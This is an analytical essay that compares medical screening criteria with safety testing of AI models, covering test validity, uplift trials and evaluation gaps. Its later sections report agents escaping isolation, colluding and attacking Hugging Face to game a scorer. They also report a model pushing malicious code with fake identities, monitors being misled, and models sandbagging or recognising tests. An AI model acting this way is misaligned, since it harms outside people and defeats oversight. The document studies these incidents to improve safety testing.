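For loss of control, it is unclear whether small transgressions lead to large ones. A model that works around a permission check to finish a task is still far from one that people cannot stop. The tendency to transgress does not always grow from one model to the next, and in OpenAI's hacking test it disappeared between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. But a change between two models in one test is weak evidence of what would happen with more access or higher stakes. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh conclude that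 the conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks are still not well enough understood, whereas misuse and attacks on critical systems have already done harm.

Wilson and Jungner would have used surveys to fill these gaps before anyone began to look for patients. They advised against combining surveys with screening, because a programme that offers treatment has to decide at the start who counts as ill, which is one of the things a survey is meant to establish. Pre-deployment testing does combine them, since developers use the same tests to learn what dangerous capabilities look like and to decide on safeguards.

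The strict criteria Wilson and Jungner recommended for diabetes suit a disease that harms people one at a time and mostly slowly, but not biological weapons or loss of control, where the first clear case could be a catastrophe. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for lawmakers, who risk entrenching ineffective rules if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait. California's law is meant to ease the dilemma by making companies disclose more of their evidence.

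### Neuroblastoma and overdiagnosis

Neuroblastoma screening is a cautionary example because it began before anyone understood how the disease progresses without treatment. *Screening for Neuroblastoma Using Urinary Catecholamines* (Woods, 2021) describes the two controlled studies that eventually settled whether the screening worked. In one, Quebec offered the urine test to all babies born between 1989 and 1994, at three weeks and six months. Researchers compared these roughly 500,000 children with 2.4 million born in places without screening.

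When Quebec screened infants for neuroblastoma, doctors diagnosed 118 cases, where 54.5 were expected. If the additional cases had been dangerous tumours caught early, fewer children should have developed advanced disease later, but the number who developed it after their first birthday did not fall. By the age of nine, 4.8 of every 100,000 children in Quebec had died of neuroblastoma, compared with between 3.3 and 5.3 in the comparison areas.

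German researchers suspected that Quebec and Japan had tested too early to catch the dangerous tumours, so they tested children at the age of one. Screening again doubled the number of cases. There were 3.5 deaths per 100,000 births in the states with screening and 3.8 in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

As in Japan, most of the tumours the test found were harmless or easily cured. Many of the lethal ones did not release the substances it measured, grew too fast for screening to catch, or resisted treatment even when small.

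Overdiagnosis means finding a real condition that would never have caused harm, whereas in a false positive the condition does not exist. According to Evans and colleagues, if 2,000 women have regular mammograms for ten years, one avoids dying of breast cancer, ten receive treatment for a growth that would never have harmed them, and 200 have a false positive.

A doctor cannot tell which patient is overdiagnosed, because a child who recovers after unnecessary chemotherapy looks like one whom chemotherapy cured. Two biases can also make survival figures misleading. In length-time bias, a test is more likely to find slow-growing tumours because they are present for longer, and those patients would have done well anyway. In lead-time bias, early detection lengthens the measured survival after diagnosis, even if patients die on the same day as they would have without it.

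New South Wales, in Australia, planned its own neuroblastoma screening programme after the encouraging Japanese results. One specialist noticed the lead-time bias and recalculated survival from the children's dates of birth instead of their dates of diagnosis. The apparent benefit vanished, so the state dropped the plan.

An AI model would be overdiagnosed if it truly had a dangerous capability but would have done no harm even without extra safeguards. This could be because nobody with bad intentions had the laboratory they also needed, or because defenders would have used the model to repair the relevant flaws before attackers could exploit them. The second case is the closest equivalent in cybersecurity to a tumour that disappears by itself. An overdiagnosed propensity might appear only in the artificial situations of a test.

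A model can also be overdiagnosed if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. Zhang describes marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what is already available. A diagnosis can therefore go out of date. The first model with a certain capability may be dangerous to release, while the tenth with the same test result adds almost no risk.

Nobody knows how common overdiagnosis is among AI models, because there is no unscreened comparison group like the children outside Quebec. When a developer flags a model, adds safeguards and then sees no catastrophe, the safeguards may have prevented one or there may have been nothing to prevent. Likewise, Japan's 97% survival rate was accurate but did not show whether screening saved lives. Lead-time bias can also arise. If developers begin to detect capabilities six months earlier, the harmless period after detection will grow by six months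 even if the safeguards have no effect.

Open-weight models offer a partial comparison, since their developers cannot supervise how people use them. In OpenAI's biology tests of August 2025, its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below a closed frontier model, and leading Chinese open-weight models did about as well. Sixteen months later, no biological attack involving any of these open-weight models is publicly known. This is weak evidence of overdiagnosis, because even if such models caused one attack every twenty years on average, the chance of seeing none in sixteen months would be about 94%.

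### How long is the latent stage?

Early detection helps only if treatment can still work. Evans and colleagues illustrate this with lung cancer, which has often spread by the time a chest X-ray can show it. A trial with 53,000 current and former heavy smokers compared X-rays with a type of CT scan that detects smaller tumours. Lung cancer killed 425 people in the X-ray group and 346 in the CT group. The CT scans detected the cancer in time for a few patients, but most of those who would have died of it still did.

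For an AI model, the time available depends on what the developer controls. A developer can postpone the release of its own model, as OpenAI did for several weeks with Astra, but it cannot stop others from building a model with the same capability. Once such a model is available to download, withholding the original no longer keeps the capability from attackers.

The delay between the best closed models and comparable open-weight ones is therefore a rough measure of the latent stage. Zhang cites the research group Epoch AI's estimate of six months to a year, as do Bengio and colleagues. That estimate is for general ability, and the delay for a particular skill can be much shorter. For example, the open-weight Kimi K2.5 was already among the best models at searching and browsing the web when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released it in January 2026. The small gap in OpenAI's biology tests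 also suggests that the delay may be shorter than six months for biological dangers.

Attackers must also be able to afford the computing power. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $10,000 when testers first detect a capability would cost about $2,800 after six months, $770 after a year and $60 after two. The pace varies widely. The cost of scoring 75% on a doctoral-level science test fell about 750-fold in under 18 months, from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents, while the average rate would have produced less than a 50-fold fall. A long cyberattack may not get cheaper as fast as a short exam question, but cost is unlikely to hold attackers back for many years.

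Together, these figures suggest that a developer who finds a new dangerous capability has perhaps six to twelve months, and sometimes less, before people whom no one supervises have something similar. In cybersecurity that is a useful head start, and Anthropic tried to use it by withholding Claude Mythos Preview from the public and giving it to selected defenders. In biology it is a short time to prepare defences such as vaccines, although an attacker would also need time for the laboratory work.

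The latent stage can also end before release. A model with a harmful propensity can do damage while its developer uses it internally, where it often has access to valuable systems, and anyone who steals the model's parameters gets the capability without waiting for a release. Neither possibility has a close parallel in phenylketonuria, where parents control a newborn's diet and the damage builds up gradually.

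Testing can itself end the latent stage. To find out whether a model can break into computer systems, testers have to give it tools and a chance to try, and in July 2026 OpenAI agents in such an evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem is greater for propensities, because one of the main ways to detect them is to watch how a model behaves in internal use, when it already has the opportunity to do harm.

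Wilson and Jungner wrote that multiple sclerosis must have some stage before its symptoms, but that doctors could not recognise it. A harmful propensity must likewise exist in a model before it causes any damage, but testers may not be able to find it while the model is still confined. They have the best chance if they test snapshots during training, before staff start using the model.

### Verdicts on the danger

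| Criterion | Cyberattack | Biological weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important problem | Met | Met | Met |
| Recognised need | Met | Met | Met |
| Understood natural history | Met in outline | Failed | Failed |
| Recognisable latent stage | Met, but short | Met, but short | Failed in current practice |

Loss of control meets the criterion of importance because it would be severe, but severity is sufficient only because models have already acted without permission on a small scale. If no such evidence were required, severity alone would justify screening for any disaster someone can imagine. This conclusion leaves open whether Christiano or the sceptics are right about the probability of losing control.

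Cyberattack meets the natural history criterion because researchers have observed every step in its course and can measure how fast attackers move, though they can't yet say whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. The criterion requires researchers to understand the course of the condition. They plainly don't for the other two dangers, so these fail rather than count as impossible to assess.

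Wilson and Jungner require a recognizable latent stage, a period when the danger can be detected before it causes harm. The risk from biological weapons meets this requirement because developers have detected worrying capabilities before any known attack. Loss of control does not, because developers let models work on real systems before they have finished testing for harmful propensities. They could change this by completing those tests first, in an environment the model cannot leave.

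## How well do the tests tell dangerous models from safe ones?

Wilson and Jungner's fifth principle calls for a suitable test, because a latent stage is useful only if a test can find the condition during it. The public health textbook HealthKnowledge equates a test's validity with its sensitivity and specificity. Geneticists later distinguished analytical validity, whether a test measures what it claims to measure, from clinical validity, whether the result predicts the disease. For example, a test can measure eye pressure accurately but still predict glaucoma poorly.

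A hacking test has analytical validity if it measures a model's ability to hack rather than, say, its memory of published answers. It has clinical validity if models that score high go on to enable more harm than models that score low.

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated test of the same name that grades chatbots on their answers to dangerous requests in 12 categories, including indiscriminate weapons. A model with a good grade resists such requests but may still be able to fulfil them. In screening terms, the grade measures the treatment (resistance to the requests) rather than the condition (the ability to fulfil them). Ghosh and colleagues warn that no evaluation can guarantee safety, and the first version of their test covers only single questions and answers, not longer conversations.

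### Predictive value

The predictive value of a result depends on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Negative predictive value = (specificity × (1 − prevalence)) / (specificity × (1 − prevalence) + (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence)

In each formula, the top line counts the correct results of one kind and the bottom line counts all results of that kind. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured them for any test of frontier models. The table applies them to 1,000 imaginary models:

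| Prevalence | Dangerous and flagged | Dangerous but cleared | Safe but flagged | Safe and cleared | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 10 | 95 | 855 | 30% | 99% |
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 50 | 450 | 89% | 82% |
| 80% | 640 | 160 | 20 | 180 | 97% | 53% |

When few models are dangerous, most alarms are false and a clean result is almost always right. As models grow stronger, a larger share will have dangerous capabilities, so alarms become more reliable and clean results less reliable. At a prevalence of 80%, almost half of the models that the test clears are dangerous, even though the test is no worse than before. People who doubted the early alarms and people who doubt today's clean results could therefore both be right about the same test.

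Because there are only a few dozen frontier models, prevalence is best understood as how likely danger seemed before the test. The arithmetic is simpler in odds. With the figures above, an alarm multiplies the odds of danger by 8 (0.8 divided by 0.1), and a clean result divides them by 4.5 (0.9 divided by 0.2). If the odds were 1 to 19 beforehand, a clean result lowers them to about 1 to 86. If the odds were even, it lowers them only to 1 to 4.5. So if each new model is more likely to be dangerous than the last, a developer that reports the same clean result each time offers less reassurance, unless it has improved the test.

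### The missing reference standard

Testers need a reference standard to measure sensitivity and specificity. In breast screening, a pathologist can examine a tissue sample after a suspicious mammogram, and researchers can count the cancers that appear between two rounds of screening to see how many the first round missed.

Nothing comparable exists for most dangers of AI models. Testers cannot find out whether a model is dangerous by releasing it and seeing what happens, because a dangerous model does no harm if nobody misuses it. If a model tests positive, the developer's safeguards may prevent the harm that would have confirmed the result. If it tests negative and someone does misuse it, investigators may never trace the harm back to the model.

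Testers can check directly whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, because an attack on a test system either works or does not. A successful attack confirms that the model has the ability, but not that anyone will use it to do harm. For other dangers, testers have to check a quick test against a slower, more realistic one. They could also plant models with known dangerous abilities among those they test, to estimate the test's sensitivity to those abilities.

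Without such checks, it is hard to say what a score means outside the test. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far the measurements in biosecurity tests are from an estimate of real-world risk.

### Automated tasks, experts and trials

The three main kinds of capability test differ in how closely they resemble actual misuse, and the most realistic ones take the longest:

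| Kind of test | What it measures | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tasks | What the model can do alone on set problems | Testers can repeat them cheaply on every model | They leave out the long exchanges between a person and a model |
| Expert red-teaming | What specialists can get from the model | Experts notice dangers that no fixed test covers | Results depend on which experts take part |
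| Uplift trials | What people achieve with the model compared with people who lack it | They measure the model's added contribution | They are slow, and results depend on the participants and tasks |

Two automated tests are common in biology evaluations. LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on research skills such as interpreting figures. Virologists with doctorates wrote the 322 questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, which cover laboratory problems. According to James Zhang, such tests are broad and repeatable but do not reproduce the back-and-forth between user and model in real misuse.

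Uplift trials come closest to a reference standard, but there is rarely time to run one before a release. Luca Righetti, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), notes that companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deploying it. Four new frontier models came out while he and his colleagues were running a single trial. He proposes running trials about every six months and using the results to judge how far to trust the quicker tests in between.

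The proposal resembles the medical practice of checking a quick screening test against a thorough examination. But it works only if the developer can tighten safeguards when a later trial turns out badly. Righetti acknowledges that it does not work for irreversible releases, including those of open-weight models.

### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of whether large language models (LLMs) help novices with hands-on biology. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Earlier public studies of laboratory work had ten participants or fewer, or covered only short tasks.

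Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to use leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete five tasks that together represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received training in safety and in using language models, but none in laboratory methods. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

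Four people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, the trial's main outcome, compared with five people without models (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The trial found no benefit, but because only nine people succeeded, the result is compatible with models more than doubling the success rate. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

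The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. Success rates were higher with models in four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. If models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in their favour about 6% of the time.

Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in growing cells was significant (79.7% against 62.5%). This comparison is weaker than the main one because people dropped out after random assignment, so those who stayed in one group may have differed from those who stayed in the other.

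Hong and colleagues also pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that models raise the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than their preregistered outcome. When they divided the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models was ahead at 21 of them.

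Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). According to Righetti, the results surprised most of these people, and several somewhat lowered their estimates of the current risk.

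Their surprise is understandable, because novices do much better with models when the work is on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outperformed experts on three of the four sets that had expert results.

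This study was only partly randomised. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with and without models, while the researchers randomly assigned the other 47 to one or the other. All participants knew whether they had a model, which could have affected how hard they tried.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that the two studies differed only partly because laboratory work requires manual skill that nobody can learn from text. They examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks of the trial participants who had used models. In one task, participants had to choose the right materials and method before starting any practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials. But many of them had also requested wrong ones, and only 29 used a combination that could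 have worked in their last attempt.

Twelve of the 56 people (21%) completed this task, but they made up 41% of the 29 who chose correctly, so the manual work may have been less of an obstacle than it first appeared. The 41% is an upper estimate, since the people who chose wrongly might have failed at the practical stage anyway. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute part of the failure to wrong advice from mid-2025 models. The 2026 models they tested no longer made several of those mistakes and coped better with badly worded questions.

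The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It is much less reassuring about late-2026 models, because better advice would remove one of the obstacles the trial revealed.

### Easy tests and hard tests

Righetti had foreseen part of this problem in an earlier article for the blog Planned Obsolescence. A model that fails an easy test, such as a biology quiz, is probably not much help in making a weapon, but passing shows little, because making a weapon takes far more than answering a quiz. Developers then turn to a harder test, and the same objection applies when a model passes it. Righetti feared that models would match experts on every available test while many decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify costly measures.

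Suppose an easy test has high sensitivity but low specificity, flagging 99% of dangerous models but clearing only 30% of safe ones. A clean result then divides the odds of danger by 30, while an alarm multiplies them by only 1.4. If a hard test does the reverse, flagging 30% of dangerous models and clearing 99% of safe ones, an alarm multiplies the odds by 30 and a clean result divides them by only 1.4. Righetti's argument applies to the easy test, and Krueger's remark that tests can show danger but not safety applies to the hard one.

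Righetti's argument also assumes that the model did as well as it could, which is doubtful in one case his article describes. The research organisation FutureHouse found that models did much worse than researchers with doctorates at correcting faulty laboratory instructions, but only the researchers could use tools.

Easy tests have since lost most of their value because they are saturated, meaning that nearly every new model scores near the top and the tests can no longer tell models apart. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities. Righetti wrote in his METR post that models had overtaken experts on most biology benchmarks. Developers are left with hard tests, on which a low score is weaker evidence that a model is safe.

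Righetti suggested starting from the most convincing test imaginable and working backwards. He described a randomised trial in which non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, each with $50,000, a simple laboratory and perhaps three months. Half would have an AI mentor. The trial by Hong and colleagues was a large step towards this, though its participants had a fully equipped laboratory and less time.

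### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how models perform in tests before release and in the real world. The gap affects measurements of both capabilities and propensities.

Tests can overstate a model's ability. In multiple-choice tests, for example, a model can sometimes find the right answer by a shortcut without solving the problem. Tests can also miss a fault. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard benchmarks barely changed.

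Tests understate a model's ability when elicitation is weak. In the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often scored higher than novices working with them, so the novices were not eliciting the models' full ability. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image, although images might have helped the models identify what had gone wrong. An uplift trial measures the model and its user together, and a determined attacker might use the model more skilfully than a student volunteer.

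Better tools can also reveal an ability that an earlier test missed. Righetti's article mentions a test of finding and exploiting one kind of software flaw, on which an early model had scored 2%. When Google's security researchers tried a newer model with tools built for the job, it scored 71%. The comparison shows that a reassuring score can quickly become obsolete, but not how much the newer model and the better tools each contributed to the increase.

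Models are also getting better at recognising tests, which adds to the problem. Bengio and colleagues also report that models exploit loopholes in tests and that some have "sandbagged" in experiments, performing worse in an evaluation than elsewhere. They caution that behaviour in experiments may not carry over to ordinary use.

Tests of propensity suffer most when a model recognizes that it is being tested, because they are meant to show what it does when it does not think it is in a test. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed a scenario from one of its own tests in 2026, newer Claude models attacked less but also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. Tests of capability are more robust. A model that recognizes one can hide an ability and produce a false negative, but it cannot produce a false positive by demonstrating an ability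 it lacks.

The harm to predictive value depends on prevalence. Suppose recognition halves the sensitivity in the earlier example, from 80% to 40%. At a prevalence of 5%, the negative predictive value falls only from 99% to 97%, which hardly anyone would notice. At 50%, it falls from 82% to 60%. A test can therefore seem reliable for years while dangerous models are rare, but its negative results become less reliable when such models become common.

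### Rare behaviour

Some faults are too rare for ordinary testing to find. If a model does something harmful once in 100,000 uses, the chance of seeing it at least once in 10,000 trials is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)<sup>10,000</sup>, or 9.5%. For a 95% chance, testers would need about 300,000 trials.

The same mathematics limits what we can conclude from trials in which no harmful event occurs. If the event has probability *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, the upper limit of the event's rate at 95% confidence. After 10,000 trials without a harmful event, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, enough to produce many such events at the scale of real use.

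These limits assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Repeating one scenario ten thousand times reveals little about other scenarios. The limits also don't hold if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. Monitoring a model while staff use it avoids some of these problems and yields far more observations, but by then the model is already working on real systems.

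Rare successes matter for capabilities too, because an attacker can keep trying. If an attack works in 1% of attempts, an attacker who tries five times has a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who tries 100 times has a 63% chance. James Zhang uses the choice between 5 and 100 attempts as an example of a decision that testers cannot make sensibly without specifying how much time and money the attacker has.

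### How late is the warning?

Even a good series of tests may give its warning late. In the model by Bova and colleagues, which ranks tests by the level of danger they can detect, the sensitivity *r* is a rate of detection per unit of danger and not a percentage. It may differ from one level to another, for instance because testers have built many easy tests and few hard ones. The chance of missing that a system has crossed a threshold *y*\* is

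exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y*\* to the system's true level.

The chance of a miss falls exponentially with the sum of the sensitivities at all levels between the threshold and the true level. If the sensitivity is the same at every level, this reduces to the earlier formula, e<sup>−*rd*</sup>.

Bova and colleagues illustrate the model with a scale of danger from 0 to 10, a threshold at 5, and AI systems that become one unit more dangerous with each step of time. They compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other:

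| | More sensitive tests (*r* = 2) | Less sensitive tests (*r* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay of the warning, if it comes | 0.5 steps | 1.5 steps |
| Typical underestimate of danger | 0.5 units | 2 units |
| Chance of no warning by level 10 | Almost none | Just under 10% |
| The same chance if sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6 | About 10% | About 40% |

If the threshold lies entirely where testing is weak, the chance of missing the crossing exceeds 80% for both sets. Saturated tests create this situation because they mostly detect capabilities below the level current models have reached. Testing only for the most extreme dangers does not solve the problem, because testers then lose track of how models are approaching the threshold. Bova and colleagues recommend balancing harder tests against tests close to the current frontier.

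The numbers are invented for illustration, and the mathematical model places all dangers on a single scale. Bova and colleagues also left out false alarms to keep the mathematics manageable. Yet in the laboratory trial, AI models that had beaten experts on biology tests gave novices no clear advantage, so a threshold based on test scores alone might have been too low.

False alarms also give a company an excuse to ignore correct warnings. Bova and colleagues list motivated reasoning among the obstacles to good testing. They say a developer close to a deadline may dismiss an early warning as false and spend its remaining effort justifying the dismissal.

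### Verdicts on the tests

Despite these faults, tests have detected real jumps in ability, such as those in the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Astra. They have also tracked slower progress. Righetti's article reports that the UK institute's researchers saw models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rise from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.

These successes show that an alarm can be correct, at least in cybersecurity, where testers can check whether an attack works. They do not establish the tests' sensitivity, which also depends on how many dangerous models the tests missed. Japan's neuroblastoma screening programme, for example, found hundreds of real tumours but missed many of the lethal ones.

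| | Cyberattack | Biological weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical validity | Met | Met for knowledge and planning only | Failed |
| Clinical validity | Cannot yet be assessed | Cannot yet be assessed | Cannot yet be assessed |
| Suitable test overall | Met for finding danger; cannot yet be assessed for ruling it out | Failed | Failed |

The verdict on clinical validity is the same throughout because nobody has compared the later harm from high-scoring models with that from low-scoring ones. Someone could attempt this comparison for cyberattacks, since they are frequent and investigators can sometimes tell which tools the attackers used.

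The biological tests fail to tell dangerous models from safe ones. Most of the quick tests are saturated, and uplift trials take so long that newer models have replaced the ones studied by the time the results appear. Developers also say they cannot rule the danger out, which supports this conclusion. A faster trial with current models could change it.

Tests for loss of control fail because models increasingly recognise them and because harmful behaviour may be too rare to appear in a feasible number of trials. Running more trials would help testers catch rare behaviour, but it would not stop models from recognising the tests. For that, testers would need scenarios that a model cannot distinguish from ordinary work.

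## Is the test itself safe and acceptable?

An accurate test can still injure people. Colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, is one of the best tests for bowel cancer. But for every 10,000 screening colonoscopies, about 3 perforate the bowel and 15 cause major bleeding, as Lin, Perdue and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Screening for Colorectal Cancer*, a review for the US Preventive Services Task Force.

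Three criteria deal with harm from the test itself. The 1968 principles require the test to be acceptable to the population. The 2008 criteria add quality assurance to keep the risks of screening small, as well as informed choice, confidentiality and respect for autonomy. In medicine, the person a test might injure has usually agreed to it and may benefit from it, but a test of an AI model's hacking ability can harm people who have never heard of it.

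### Tests that caused attacks

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began an experiment with ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) try to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) carried out for METR.

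Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible by mistake, so they looked for ways to trick the program that scored them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, although the agents recognised that this was outside their task. They had already found a way to produce the right answers, but believed that the program would check how they had got them. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

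The second case came later in July, at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of these runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which made 43 attempts in all, and the other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

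In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. But it admitted that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, and that this depended on people being vigilant. The risk is harder to justify because AISI ran the exercise to compare a new simulated network with an older one, not to decide whether a model was safe to release.

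Anthropic found four more incidents in its own records, all in tests that the same outside partner had built. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic reports that in the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious program that 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

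Such incidents are rare across all hacking tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of tests in which a model might have had internet access and found six runs in which a model entered outside systems, or about 4 in 100,000. The true rate may be higher because the search missed a group of records that contained the fourth incident.

By that count, hacking tests go wrong less often than colonoscopies perforate the bowel. But a perforation injures one patient, while a single run of Mythos 5 affected at least 15 systems. Developers also run these tests many thousands of times, so even a low rate produces incidents. The rate depends heavily on the model and the conditions. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in 21% of its runs.

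### Replaying the attack

AISI could not tell from the original records when Mythos 5 realised it was acting in the real world. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues therefore recreated the test in simulation, where no real person could be harmed (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They studied how the model behaved and reasoned during the test, and separately asked it what its task allowed.

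As in the original incident, Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less pronounced results in other companies' models.

Anthropic's experiments based on its own incidents were slightly more encouraging. Mythos 5 stopped when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet, but weaker evidence made little difference. An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Instructions and warnings can therefore help, but testers cannot rely on them alone.

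Testers also can't rely on newer models to act safely. In Anthropic's simulated version of one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and its successors Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models recognizing the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Either way, 30% is far too high for testers to leave a model any way to reach real systems.

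### Which precautions were missing?

AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure what a model could do for a capable attacker, who would also have internet access. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Anthropic's failure, as the company admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), was to rely largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and to pay too little attention to tests that outside partners ran.

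Several precautions were missing in more than one case:

| Precaution | Before the incidents | Since the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting internet access | AISI allowed it by default; Anthropic's partner left it open by mistake | AISI requires a justification for access; Anthropic requires partners to isolate tests by default and verify this each time |
| Watching tests as they run | AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm only after days of attacks; Anthropic mostly reviewed samples afterwards | Both have introduced monitoring that can stop a run |
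| Setting tasks that a model can solve | Some OpenAI tasks were impossible; faulty AISI prompts made some tasks seem so | AISI has added checks; Anthropic requires its partners to make them |
| Stating what is off limits | AISI did not tell models to leave outsiders alone; the partner's prompts set no limits on targets | Anthropic requires every prompt to state the permitted targets and actions |

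AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests until it had made its changes. By 1 October it was able to resume most testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic also paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and resumed them under the new rules.

OpenAI's case shows why disconnecting a test from the internet may not be enough. Its models had used a previously unknown flaw to escape a sealed environment. The company has since built offline environments for training and testing, and used its strongest models to attack them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet among the findings. It is better for OpenAI to find these weaknesses itself, but they also suggest that an environment designed to be sealed may not be.

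In Anthropic's trials, the new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught behaviour like that in the incidents. But a separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the worst case because it classified the environment as simulated based on Mythos 5's reasoning. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) advises testers not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown.

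The surest precaution is to simulate everything outside the model. AISI did this when it tested GPT-6 Astra before release, using other language models to play the computers and people that Astra encountered, so no real attack was possible. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own test, by contrast, Sol had often attacked the surrounding security systems and Astra never had.

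Simulation makes the test safer, but it may be less convincing than the real world. A model that attacks a simulated person may have recognised the simulation and concluded that nobody would suffer. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat such an attack as important evidence anyway, because Mythos 5 reached the same conclusion about real people. Their advice is sensible when a model attacks, but it does not make the result easier to trust when a model does not attack.

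### Acceptable to whom?

Developers worry about trade secrets. OpenAI gave the METR investigators six days on its premises and more than a thousand complete records of agents' actions and reasoning. In return, it could remove any non-public information from their report except the basic terms of the work, and it limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. These terms made the investigation possible but limited what readers could check. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. They also admit that they considered the risk that a harsh process would discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

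METR has since called for independent investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether the agents colluded or deceived people, and whether the behaviour can be traced to particular training. A full investigation could take months, so METR suggests publishing basic facts earlier. That would help the people affected, who need to know quickly what happened to their systems but have little use for a company's training methods.

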